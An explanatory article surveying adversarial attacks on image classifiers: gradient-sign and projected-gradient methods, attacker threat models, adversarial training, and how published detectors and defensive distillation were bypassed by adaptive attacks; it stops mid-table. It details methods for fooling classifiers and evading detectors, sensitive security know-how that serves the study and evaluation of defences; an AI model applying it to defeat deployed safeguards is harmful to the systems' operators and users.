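# Defences that hide gradients or model details, and whether attacks that ignore them are realistic

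## How do attackers fool a machine-learning model?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. For example, an attacker can alter the brightness of a photograph's pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, so that a model that had correctly labelled it a dog now labels it a truck. According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), researchers showed in 2004 that linear spam filters had this weakness, and in 2013 two groups independently found a method that worked on neural networks.

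Researchers have since proposed many defences, but *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) observes that other researchers quickly refute most papers that propose one. Often the defence had passed its developers' tests because the test attack relied on information that the defence happened to spoil, or because the developers assumed an attacker who did not know the defence was there. Carlini and colleagues say that tests should assume an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works, a principle they describe as widely held. NIST also calls for testing against strong attacks adapted to the defence.

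### Scores, loss and gradient

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes (cats, trucks, aeroplanes and so on). Each photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three colour values per pixel, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. From these it computes ten scores, one per class, called logits. A function called softmax converts the logits $z_i$ into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each one and dividing by the total:

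$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a model has three classes and gives logits of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for truck, the probabilities are 66%, 24% and 10%.

The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the model is on one input. It is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. The loss here is 0.42 if the picture shows a cat and 1.42 if it shows a dog. The gradient is a list of numbers that measure how the loss changes as each part of the input changes. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, so its gradient has 3,072 numbers. The attacker can use the sign of each number to see whether raising or lowering the corresponding colour value increases the loss. Backpropagation, the algorithm developers already use for training, computes the whole gradient in one forward and one backward pass through the network.

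Lecture notes from MIT compare attacking a model to training it. Training adjusts the model's weights (its internal parameters) to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise the loss. Anyone equipped to train a network therefore has most of the software needed to attack it.

### How small is a small change?

The perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$, is the largest change an attacker is allowed to make to the input. Two measures of change are common. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance between the original and changed inputs, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

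The standard L-infinity budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.031, or about 8 of the 256 brightness levels (papers write it as 8/255 or 8/256). The attacker may change all 3,072 values in an image, but none by more than that. Changing every value by the full amount produces an L2 distance of about 1.7. A common L2 budget for the same images is 0.5, which forbids that change but lets the attacker change one value by half the brightness range.

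Neither distance matches human eyesight very well. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which built attacks for both, acknowledged that no distance measures perceptual similarity perfectly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a 2023 textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, gives the example of a picture shifted sideways by one pixel, which looks the same even though its L2 distance from the original can be huge. Researchers still use these budgets because they make claims precise enough to check. Carlini and colleagues concede that the budgets match real threats poorly, but they think a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too.

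An ordinary network has no resistance to attacks within the standard budget of 8/255. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that a typical CIFAR-10 network labels 94.78% of unaltered photographs correctly, but 0% under attack at that budget.

### Many tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) works out the arithmetic behind this result for a linear classifier, where it is simplest. The classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and picks one of two classes according to whether the total is positive or negative. To lower the total, an attacker subtracts $\varepsilon$ from each input with a positive weight and adds $\varepsilon$ to each input with a negative weight. Every change lowers the total, so with $n$ inputs and weights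 of average size $m$, the total falls by $\varepsilon m n$.

If a linear model has 3,072 inputs with weights of average size 0.01, an attacker who can change each input by up to 0.031 can lower the score by 0.031 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.95. A photograph that scored +0.5 would then score −0.45. In a logistic model, this reduces the probability of the correct class from 62% to 39%, which changes the predicted label.

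Random noise of the same size barely moves the score. If the attacker chose at random whether to raise or lower each input, most of the contributions would cancel. With weights of equal size, the typical shift would be around 0.017, some 55 times smaller than the deliberate shift. To get the full shift, the attacker needs to know the sign of each weight. The shift also grows with the number of inputs. A standard photograph from ImageNet, a collection of larger images, has 150,528 values. With weights of the same size, changing each value by the same 0.031 would move the score by about 47.

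Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They used a budget of 0.25. The digits are nearly pure black and white, so people can still read them even with a budget that high.

### One large step, or many small ones

A neural network is not linear, but the gradient can stand in for the weights. That gives the one-step sign attack, which its inventors called the fast gradient sign method:

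1. Run the input $x$ through the model and compute the loss for the correct label $y$.
2. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the input.
3. Add $\varepsilon$ to every value whose gradient is positive and subtract $\varepsilon$ from every value whose gradient is negative.
4. Clip anything that has left the range 0 to 1.

The altered image is $x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$, where $\theta$ is the weights and $L$ is the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues made one neural network for handwritten digits misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, again at a budget of 0.25.

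Projected gradient descent repeats the same move in smaller pieces. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original input.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point.
3. Move every value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient's sign.
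4. Project: pull any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back to the limit, and clip to the range 0 to 1.
5. Go back to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds. A thorough attacker then restarts from other random points and keeps the best result.

The method is called "descent" even though the attacker climbs the loss, because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. Both methods try to make the model give any wrong label. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label instead lowers the loss for that label, which is harder.

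The small steps matter because a gradient describes the loss accurately only near the point where the attacker computed it. One large step relies on that gradient all the way to the edge of the budget. This works for a linear model, whose slope never changes, but a network's slope does change. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found significantly more non-linearity along the sign attack's direction than along random ones. That finding fits poorly with the theory that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear, though the attack still works. An attacker who recomputes the gradient after each small step can adjust to the changing slope.

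Mądry and colleagues measured the difference on a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist attack. It labelled 87.3% of unaltered photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of two brightness levels each, and 45.8% under twenty steps. A tester who stopped at one step would have overstated this network's robustness by about ten percentage points.

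They also ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, likewise thought that which optimiser an attack used mattered far less than whether it was iterative, and ran between 100 and 10,000 iterations as needed.

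### What the attacker has access to

Both methods need gradients, and computing gradients directly requires the model's weights, which not every attacker has. A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and permitted changes. Of these, access varies the most from paper to paper.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, its weights and its defence. If the defence draws random numbers, Athalye and colleagues assume the attacker knows the distribution but not the particular draw. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see inside the model and can at most send it inputs. Some services return the probabilities or logits for each input, and an attacker can use these to estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the scores change. Others return only the final label. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) made label-only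 attacks a separate category, arguing that deployed systems rarely reveal their scores. NIST treats black-box attacks as the most practical, since they use only the interfaces that ordinary customers use, and white-box attacks as a way to test a system against the worst case. Knowledge of the defence is separate from access to the model, since an oblivious attacker may have every weight of the undefended model without knowing that a defence is in place.

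An attacker without the target's weights can also use a transfer attack, which is built on one model and used against another. The model it is built on is called the surrogate, or substitute. Because the attacker has the surrogate's weights, the attacker can run projected gradient descent on it as usual, without the target's gradients. Transfer attacks can succeed because models with different designs and training data often make the same mistake on the same altered input.

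How well an attack computed on a surrogate model works depends on how the surrogate was trained. When Mądry and colleagues computed the seven-step attack on a separately trained copy of their resistant network, the original's accuracy fell to 64.2%, compared with 50.0% under the direct attack. When they used a copy trained in the ordinary way, the original's accuracy was 86.0%, just below its 87.3% on unaltered photographs.

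### Adversarial training

The obvious way to make a model resist adversarial examples is to train it on them. Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

The inner part is the attack, which finds the change $\delta$ within the budget that most raises the loss on each training image. The outer part is training, which chooses weights that keep the average of those worst losses low. In practice, the developer takes a batch of images, runs projected gradient descent on each against the current weights, and updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. The developer then repeats this with the next batch, using the updated weights to compute the new attacks.

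The robustness gained from adversarial training depends heavily on the inner attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit network with the one-step attack, and its error rate on one-step adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2%, so altered images help little unless the alterations are chosen to fool the network. But Mądry and colleagues found that with large perturbation budgets, a network can overfit to the narrow set of examples the one-step attack produces and then show no robustness against projected gradient descent. They therefore trained with a many-step attack.

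Adversarial training is the standard example of a defence that does not depend on hiding anything. The attacker can have the weights, the training code and the value of $\varepsilon$, and can compute useful gradients. Athalye and colleagues, whose paper is mostly about defences that disrupt gradients, attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with full access and measured 47% accuracy, in line with the original claim.

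Adversarial training requires much more computation, because seven attack steps per image add seven gradient computations before each update of the weights. It also lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs; the same architecture reached 95.2% with ordinary training. The protection is specific to the chosen budget and gives only limited benefit under other distance measures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from the public leaderboard RobustBench with undefended ones. The 98 CIFAR-10 models in the 8/255 category averaged 53.44% accuracy under attack and 87.49% on unaltered photographs, the latter 7.59 points below undefended models of the same or similar architecture. The most robust of them reached 93.6% on unaltered photographs and 75.28% under attack, so it still mislabels about one photograph in four when an attacker may shift the colours by up to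 eight levels.

### One success outweighs any number of failures

The true robust accuracy may be lower than 75.28%. A model's true robust accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly and that no permitted change can make it mislabel. Testers can't try every permitted change. Each of an image's 3,072 values can move up to eight levels in either direction, which gives it 17 possible settings and makes roughly $10^{3780}$ versions of a single photograph. Testers instead run the strongest attacks they have and count the images that the model still labels correctly. Salvatore and colleagues point out that the result is only an upper bound, because someone may yet find a stronger attack.

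Athalye and colleagues stressed that attackers and defenders face very different burdens of proof. An attacker can refute a defence with one method that works within the budget and access the defence claimed to withstand, while the defender has to show that no such method exists, which no number of failed attacks can prove. Mathematical proof partly solves this problem. Some methods can guarantee that no adversarial example lies within a given distance of a particular image, but Carlini and colleagues noted that such a proof covers only the images someone has checked, and that the methods usually require a network designed with the proof in mind.

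Without a proof that no adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget, an attack may have failed only because it searched badly. A defence that spoils the gradients makes projected gradient descent search badly but does not remove the adversarial examples, so a model's accuracy under that attack alone does not show whether any exist.

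## Who is the attacker who knows the model but not the defence?

Suppose a company downloads a public image classifier and adds a detector that rejects suspicious pictures. An oblivious attacker, who doesn't know the detector exists, downloads the same classifier, runs projected gradient descent on it and submits the resulting picture. Many papers that propose defences report results against this attacker, often under a name that suggests a stronger attacker.

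### Three levels of knowledge

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defined the oblivious attacker, whom they called zero-knowledge, in order to test ten detectors. A detector tries to reject adversarial examples instead of labelling them correctly. Their three attackers differ mainly in what they know about it:

| Attacker | Has the classifier's weights | Knows a defence exists | Knows its type | Has its parameters |
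|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge (oblivious) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Limited-knowledge | Yes, if the detector is a separate model | Yes | Yes, and how the developer trained it | No |
| Perfect-knowledge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The limited-knowledge attacker doesn't have the exact training data either, so they have to train a surrogate detector on other data and hope the attack transfers to the real one.

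Carlini and Wagner credited this scheme to Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, a study of malware detection first published in 2013. That paper has only two of the three attackers: one who has the trained classifier, and one who knows its type and features but has to collect data and train a surrogate. Both are defined by what they know about the classifier, because the malware detector was itself the classifier and had no added defence. Carlini and Wagner applied these levels of knowledge to the defence and added the zero-knowledge attacker. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, later explained that this new attacker was meant to be extremely weak, to show that some defences fail even against it.

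The term "zero-knowledge" has caused some confusion. *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field by Biggio and Roli (2017), uses it for a black-box attacker, whereas Carlini and Wagner's zero-knowledge attacker has all of the classifier's weights.

### What "grey-box" means

"Grey-box" is supposed to describe something between white-box and black-box, but papers use it for attackers with very different knowledge.

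Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tried to remove adversarial changes by cropping, compressing or rebuilding each picture before classifying it. They used "grey-box" for the oblivious attacker, who knows the model but not the defence. *Countering Adversarial Examples* (2021) uses the term the same way, as does *DAFAR* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2021), which describes a detector that reconstructs each picture from the classifier's internal features and rejects it if the reconstruction is poor.

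Other papers define the grey-box attacker differently. SHIELD, a defence from 2018, compresses different parts of a picture by random amounts and takes a vote among four networks. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (Cornelius, Das and colleagues, 2019) describes SHIELD's original grey-box attacker as someone who knows only the networks' architecture. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples using Neural Fingerprinting*, Dathathri, Zheng and colleagues (2018) trained a network to respond in prearranged ways to a secret set of small changes, which serve as a key. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021), a review of detectors, uses yet another definition.

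| Where the term appears | The grey-box attacker knows | The grey-box attacker does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues; Liu and colleagues | The classifier's architecture and weights | That there is a defence |
| SHIELD's original tests | The architecture | The weights, or that there is a defence |
| Dathathri and colleagues | The weights, and how the defender draws the secret changes | The secret changes themselves |
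| Biggio and Roli | The input features and usually the kind of model | The weights and the training data |
| Aldahdooh and colleagues | The training data | The architecture |

Two grey-box results may therefore not be comparable. A high detection rate for DAFAR is measured against an attacker who does not know about DAFAR, while the same rate for Neural Fingerprinting is measured against one who understands the method and lacks only the key. *ATHENA* (Meng, Su and colleagues, 2020) lists zero-knowledge and grey-box as separate threat models, although Guo and colleagues would treat them as the same.

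The term "white-box" also has more than one meaning in these papers. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, report white-box results for a network that cleans up pictures before classification. They acknowledge in a footnote that these attacks are oblivious by Carlini and Wagner's definition. In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018), the white-box attacker can see the classifier's weights. For Athalye and colleagues, a white-box attacker has access to the defence as well. Yu, Yu and Li (2019), in *AuxBlocks*, call the oblivious attacker "static", or a partial white-box attacker.

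*SoK* (2024) argued that the field still lacked a proper framework for describing what attackers know. Aldahdooh and colleagues offer a simple improvement, which is to state the attacker's knowledge of the classifier and of the detector separately. A reader could then spot an oblivious attacker immediately.

### Why developers assume an oblivious attacker

Liu and colleagues test DAFAR mainly against an attacker who does not know about it, for two reasons. They argue that confidentiality and product packaging make it hard to learn everything about a commercial model and its defences. They also leave DAFAR out of the threat model because it is a plug-in, which a developer can attach or remove without affecting the classifier.

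The confidentiality argument doesn't fit DAFAR's grey-box attacker, who has the classifier's weights, because packaging that hides a defence should hide those weights too. Even if it is hard to learn *everything* about a defence, an attacker may still learn its type, and would then have limited knowledge rather than none. The plug-in argument doesn't support this choice of attacker either, because how easily a developer can install a defence has no bearing on what an attacker knows about it.

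Liao and colleagues argue that white-box attacks are less likely in practice, so defences against black-box attacks are more desirable. That is a good reason to run black-box tests, which they did by computing attacks on a network they had not used to train the denoiser. But their argument doesn't explain why an attacker who has the classifier's weights would be unaware of the denoiser.

The assumption makes most sense when a company adds a private defence to a public classifier, as in the example above. Even then, the attacker can guess at the defence. Athalye and Carlini say that any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place and try to get round it. They add that in the ordinary black-box threat model, the attacker already knows about the defence and lacks only its exact parameters. Cornelius and colleagues note that there are few enough known defences for an attacker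 to try them all. An attacker whose pictures keep getting rejected also has good reason to suspect a detector.

Cornelius and colleagues also measured how much it helps to guess correctly. They attacked SHIELD with 1,000 ImageNet photographs, a budget of 16 brightness levels and 20 steps of projected gradient descent:

| What the attacker had | SHIELD's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 63.3% |
| The architecture only | 38.1% |
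| The architecture and the defence's type and settings, with one surrogate network | 30.3% |
| The same, with four surrogate networks | 21.4% |
| Everything, including the weights | 1.7% |

Knowing the type of defence helped the attacker, but knowing the weights helped more. The weights mattered even more when the attacker wanted a particular wrong label, in this case the one the model considered least likely. That harder attack succeeded 64.3% of the time with all the weights. Without them it never succeeded, whether or not the attacker knew about SHIELD's compression, so keeping the defence secret as well added no measurable protection.

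### Failing settles the matter, but passing does not

An attacker who knows about a defence can always ignore it, so the perfect-knowledge attacker can use any attack that the oblivious attacker can. A defence that fails against the oblivious attacker must therefore fail against the perfect-knowledge attacker too, so Carlini and Wagner treated the oblivious test as one that any defence should pass easily. They considered the limited-knowledge test interesting only if the oblivious attack had failed and the perfect-knowledge attack had succeeded.

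Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, refuted the AmI defence using only the oblivious test. AmI is a detector for face recognition. It makes a second copy of the network in which certain important neurons have more influence, and rejects a picture if the two copies disagree. Carlini ignored AmI when making his adversarial examples. He picked a wrong label at random, made an example that the original network assigned to that label with high confidence, and checked whether the second copy made the same mistake. If it didn't, he tried again.

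The attack succeeded on every picture within a budget of 0.01, after a median of 25 attempts. AmI detected none of the final adversarial examples, although it wrongly rejected 9.9% of ordinary pictures. *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023) replied that AmI is very sensitive to its settings and resists Carlini's attack with different ones. The point about settings is fair, but it only shows that a retuned AmI can withstand an attack that ignores it. Carlini expected an attack aimed at AmI to be much more efficient.

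Passing the oblivious test is weak evidence because the attacker never tried to beat the defence. Liao and colleagues' denoiser won first place in a competition for defences. Athalye and Carlini ran standard projected gradient descent through the denoiser and the classifier together. Accuracy fell to 0% at a perturbation budget of 4/255, and they could force any label they chose. The denoiser is an ordinary neural network with no randomness and doesn't hide gradients. It had looked strong in the original white-box tests because those attacks left it out of the gradient calculation.

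In papers that test both kinds of attacker, defences can do much worse against the one who knows about them. Yu and colleagues add extra classifying branches to a network and let them vote. On CIFAR-10, this kept accuracy at 74.4% against projected gradient descent computed on the original network, but at only about 54.6% when the attacker targeted the branches as well. ATHENA, by Meng and colleagues, combines many networks, each given a differently transformed picture. They report improvements of 8% to 96% over an undefended model on handwritten digits, depending on the attack, when the attacker was unaware of ATHENA. When the attacker took the combination into account, the error rate was usually only 10% to 20% lower than the undefended model's.

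Testers can also run an oblivious attack by accident. Cornelius noticed that some adversarial pictures fooled another implementation of SHIELD but not the published code. The published code was still cropping each picture during testing, a step intended only for training, and the original attacks had not allowed for it. The cropping accounted for a significant part of SHIELD's reported robustness.

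*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments (2014)* had already noted that testing against uninformed attackers may make a classifier look more secure, and that researchers therefore often assumed that the attacker knew at least the learning algorithm and the features.

### The test of ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner took their ten detectors from seven recent papers. They rebuilt seven of the detectors themselves because the developers had not released the code. They used two data sets: CIFAR-10, and MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Without an attack, their classifiers were right 91.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 99.4% on MNIST.

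Projected gradient descent looks for the most damaging change within a fixed budget. Carlini and Wagner used an attack of their own that looks for the smallest change that works. To turn an image $x$ into an image $x'$ that the classifier gives a chosen wrong label $t$, it minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

where $Z$ gives the logits. The first term keeps the change small. The second falls until the logit for $t$ exceeds every other logit by $\kappa$, so a larger $\kappa$ produces a more confident mistake. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two, and the attack searches for a good value. A defence that works should either stop this attack or force it to make larger changes, which Carlini and Wagner measured as the mean L2 distance from the original image.

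One of the detectors, by Kathrin Grosse and colleagues, retrains the classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner trained it on examples from the same attack they planned to use. On MNIST, the detector then caught 98.5% of the oblivious attacker's images and labelled half of the rest correctly, so fewer than 1% of the attacks worked. But when they ran the same attack on the retrained network, the attack succeeded every time, and the mean distance between the original and adversarial images rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

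Zhitao Gong and colleagues had built a similar detector as a separate network, which caught 98% of oblivious attacks. To beat it, an attacker has to fool two networks at once. Carlini and Wagner combined them into a single function, $G$, which keeps the classifier's logits unchanged and adds one more for an extra class, "adversarial". The extra logit is

$$(1 + Z_D)\cdot \max_j Z_{F,j}$$

where $Z_F$ is the list of the classifier's logits and $Z_D$ is the detector's score, which is positive when the detector flags an image. Suppose the classifier's highest logit is 2.0, for cat. If the detector's score is 0.5, the extra class gets 1.5 × 2.0 = 3.0, which beats cat, and $G$ labels the image adversarial. If the score is −0.5, the extra class gets only 1.0 and cat wins. The attacker can now treat $G$ as an ordinary classifier. Any image that $G$ assigns to the chosen wrong label fools the classifier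 and also gets past the detector. This attack succeeded every time too, at a mean distance of 2.31.

For the limited-knowledge test, they split the training data in half, trained one network on each half, and attacked one network using only the weights of the other. The attack succeeded 98% of the time both against ordinary networks, at a mean distance of 5.1, and against networks with Grosse's defence, at a mean distance of 5.3. The attacker had to make much larger changes without the target's weights, whether or not the network was defended. The defence increased the mean distance by only 4%.

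The table gives the results for all ten. An arrow shows the mean distance without and with the defence.

| Defence | Oblivious attacker | Perfect-knowledge attacker | Limited-knowledge attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse) | Caught 98.5% on MNIST | 100% success, 2.05 → 2.26 | 98% success, 5.1 → 5.3 |
| Separate detector (Gong) | Caught 98% on MNIST | 100% success, 2.05 → 2.31 | Same result as for Grosse |
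| Detector reading the classifier's inner layers | Caught 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | Evaded, 0.169 → 0.227 | 84% success, or 98% with larger changes |
| Principal components of the image | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | Evaded | Not reported |
| Classifier using only the main components | Not reported | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network | Not reported |
| Principal components of inner layers | First stage caught 62% on MNIST, with 37% false alarms | Not reported | Not reported |
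| Statistical comparison of sets of images | Failed on both data sets | Not reported | Not reported |
| Similarity to training images in the last hidden layer | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | Evaded on MNIST, 2.05 → 3.81 | Evaded at the same distance |
| Disagreement under random dropout | Caught 75% on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% success, 2.05 → 3.68 on MNIST | 90% success, or 98% at 4.23 |
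| Blurring the image | Undid 80% of low-confidence attacks | Evaded with no increase | Not reported |

Carlini and Wagner report that six of the ten were significantly less effective than believed even against the oblivious attacker, but they don't say which six. Against the perfect-knowledge attacker, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data.

One detector appeared to work on MNIST because of a quirk of the data. Principal component analysis describes each image as a combination of patterns, ordered from most to least by how much the images vary along them. The detector found adversarial digits by their unusual weights on the last patterns. Those patterns mostly describe the pixels around the edge, which are almost always black in MNIST and which the attack had lightened slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no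 such border. Even on MNIST, an attacker who knew how the detector worked could leave the last patterns unchanged.

The dropout detector was the only one of the ten defences that Carlini and Wagner did not call completely broken. It runs the classifier 30 times with different parts randomly switched off, and rejects the image if the answers vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with a combined function like $G$, and the detector still caught 60% of the resulting images. They found that the detector's score was computed from probabilities instead of logits, which made it very hard for the attack to find a suitable $c$. So they changed the loss and looked for images that fooled many versions of the network at once, each with random parts switched off. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, it needed changes about five times larger than usual, though they were still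 invisible to people. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after their first informed attack, they would have greatly overestimated the detector.

### Old attacks make the same assumption

A developer who runs only a list of published attacks can claim to test against a white-box attacker and still end up testing against an oblivious one. Standard attacks try to raise the classifier's loss and aren't designed to evade a detector invented later. An attacker who can only use the list therefore behaves much like one who doesn't know about the detector.

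Liu and colleagues tested DAFAR with four well-known attacks. On MNIST, it caught every example from the one-step sign attack, at every strength they tried, and wrongly rejected only 0.16% of ordinary images. They call DAFAR attack-independent because they trained it without adversarial examples, and it therefore can't have overfitted to those four attacks. But DAFAR rejects images that it reconstructs badly, and an informed attacker would look for adversarial examples that it reconstructs well, which none of the four attacks does. Since DAFAR is made of neural networks, an attacker could try adding the reconstruction error to the loss, much as Carlini and Wagner did with the detectors they attacked.

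A list of attacks can also be out of date before any attacker adapts to the defence. The detector that reads inner layers caught 99% of examples from two older attacks. Against Carlini and Wagner's newer attack, which also ignored the detector, it caught 81%, with 28% false alarms. Liao and colleagues tested their denoiser with one-step and four-step sign attacks, which they had also used to train it.

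Guo and colleagues criticised other defences that rely on the attacker using a particular distance measure or number of steps, because the attacker can change the attack. They said this violated Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except a replaceable key. Yet for their own main results, they used four published attack methods and assumed the attacker was unaware of the defence. Their best defence stopped 60% of these attacks, but Athalye and colleagues later found that an attacker could bypass each of the transformations.

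Running a standard attack through the whole defended system, as Athalye and Carlini did with the denoiser, can help, but only if the defence has usable gradients. Pixel Deflection replaces randomly chosen pixels with their neighbours, and that step has no useful gradient for projected gradient descent. Athalye and Carlini had to replace the step with an approximation before they could reduce that defence's accuracy to 0% as well.

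## How do defences come to hide gradients?

Pixel Deflection has no useful gradient because its developers added a step that gradient descent cannot follow. Other defences lose their gradients by accident, through numerical rounding or a flaw in the training method. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term gradient masking for techniques that produce a model without useful gradients.

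Their example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the most similar training example. Its output stays the same until the input gets closer to an example from another class, then switches completely, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. But Goodfellow and colleagues had already fooled nearest-neighbour classifiers with adversarial examples computed on a smoothed version. OpenAI describes gradient masking as an entire category of failed defences.

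### Three loss curves

Suppose a model has a single input and two classes. The input is currently 0.5, and the attacker may move it by up to 0.1 in either direction. With two classes, the model gives the wrong label once the loss exceeds 0.69, because the probability of the correct class is then below 50%. Here are three models that an attacker might face:

| Model | Loss between 0.4 and 0.6 | Gradient at 0.5 | Errors within the budget |
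|---|---|---|---|
| No nearby errors | Rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.3 | 1 | None |
| Errors that are hard to find by gradient | Flat at 0.2 as far as 0.57, then climbs to 2 | 0 | From about 0.58 |
| Gradient that cannot be computed | Flat at 0.2 as far as 0.5, then climbs to 2 in ten equal jumps | 0, and undefined at each jump | From 0.53 |

Projected gradient descent starting at 0.5 finds no adversarial example for any of the models, but only the one with no nearby errors is robust. Its gradient correctly leads the attack to 0.6, where the loss is highest but the label is still right.

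The other two models both mask their gradients, but the staircase is much easier to attack. An attacker who compares its loss at 0.50 and 0.52 will see which way it rises. On the flat curve, the attacker has to look as far as 0.57 to see any change in the loss. A flat curve with a small bump near 0.45 would be even harder to attack, because the gradient could lead the attacker away from the error. With one input, the attacker could try every value, but trying every combination is impossible with the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 photograph.

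Some developers flatten the curve deliberately. Deep contractive networks, for example, are trained with a loss that penalises large gradients. A survey by Papernot, McDaniel and two other researchers, also titled *SoK*, shows why this has limited value. It includes a drawing of the defended model's flat curve beside the curve of a surrogate model, which still slopes towards the error. The attacker can follow the surrogate's slope and then try the result on the defended model. The researchers concluded that this can defeat any defence that hinders the search for errors without removing them.

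### Defensive distillation

In 2016, Papernot and colleagues counted defensive distillation among the two defences with the greatest empirical success, alongside adversarial training. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, had adapted it from distillation, a method for training a small network to imitate a large one. Both methods use a softmax with an extra number $T$, called the temperature:

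$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary softmax, and higher temperatures make the probabilities more even. In the earlier example, logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 gave probabilities of 66% for cat, 24% for dog and 10% for truck. At a temperature of 100, the same logits give 33.7%, 33.3% and 33.0%.

Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a network in the usual way, but at a high temperature, such as 100.
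2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities. A badly written 7 might get 60% for 7 and 40% for 1.
3. Train a second network of the same design at the same temperature, using those probabilities as labels.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

Papernot and colleagues expected the richer labels to make the second network smoother, so that small changes to an image would have less effect. They also showed that if the logits stay the same, raising the temperature shrinks the gradient of every probability.

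But the logits grow to compensate. To give cat 66% at a temperature of 100, the network has to produce logits of 200, 100 and 10. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, measured this growth on MNIST. The absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at a temperature of 100. When the developer sets the temperature back to 1, these large logits go into the softmax without being scaled down.

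The effect on the gradient is easiest to see with two classes. If the correct class leads by a gap of $g$ between the logits, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_x L = -\frac{1}{1+e^{g}}\,\nabla_x g$$

For a gap of $g$, the fraction is about $e^{-g}$. With a gap of 10, it is 0.000045, which is small but usable. With a gap of 1,000, it is about $10^{-434}$. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent a positive number smaller than about $10^{-45}$, so the computer rounds the fraction to zero, as it would for any gap above about 104. It then multiplies this zero by the slope of the gap with respect to the image, so the computed gradient is zero however steep that slope is.

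Papernot and colleagues took the tiny gradients as evidence that the defence worked. At a temperature of 100, the average gradient was below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 for the undistilled network.

They tested the defence with an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount and gives up after altering 112 values. It made 900 attempts on each network, trying to turn each of 100 images into each of the nine wrong classes. Its success rate fell as the temperature rose:

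| Training temperature | Attack success on MNIST | Attack success on CIFAR-10 |
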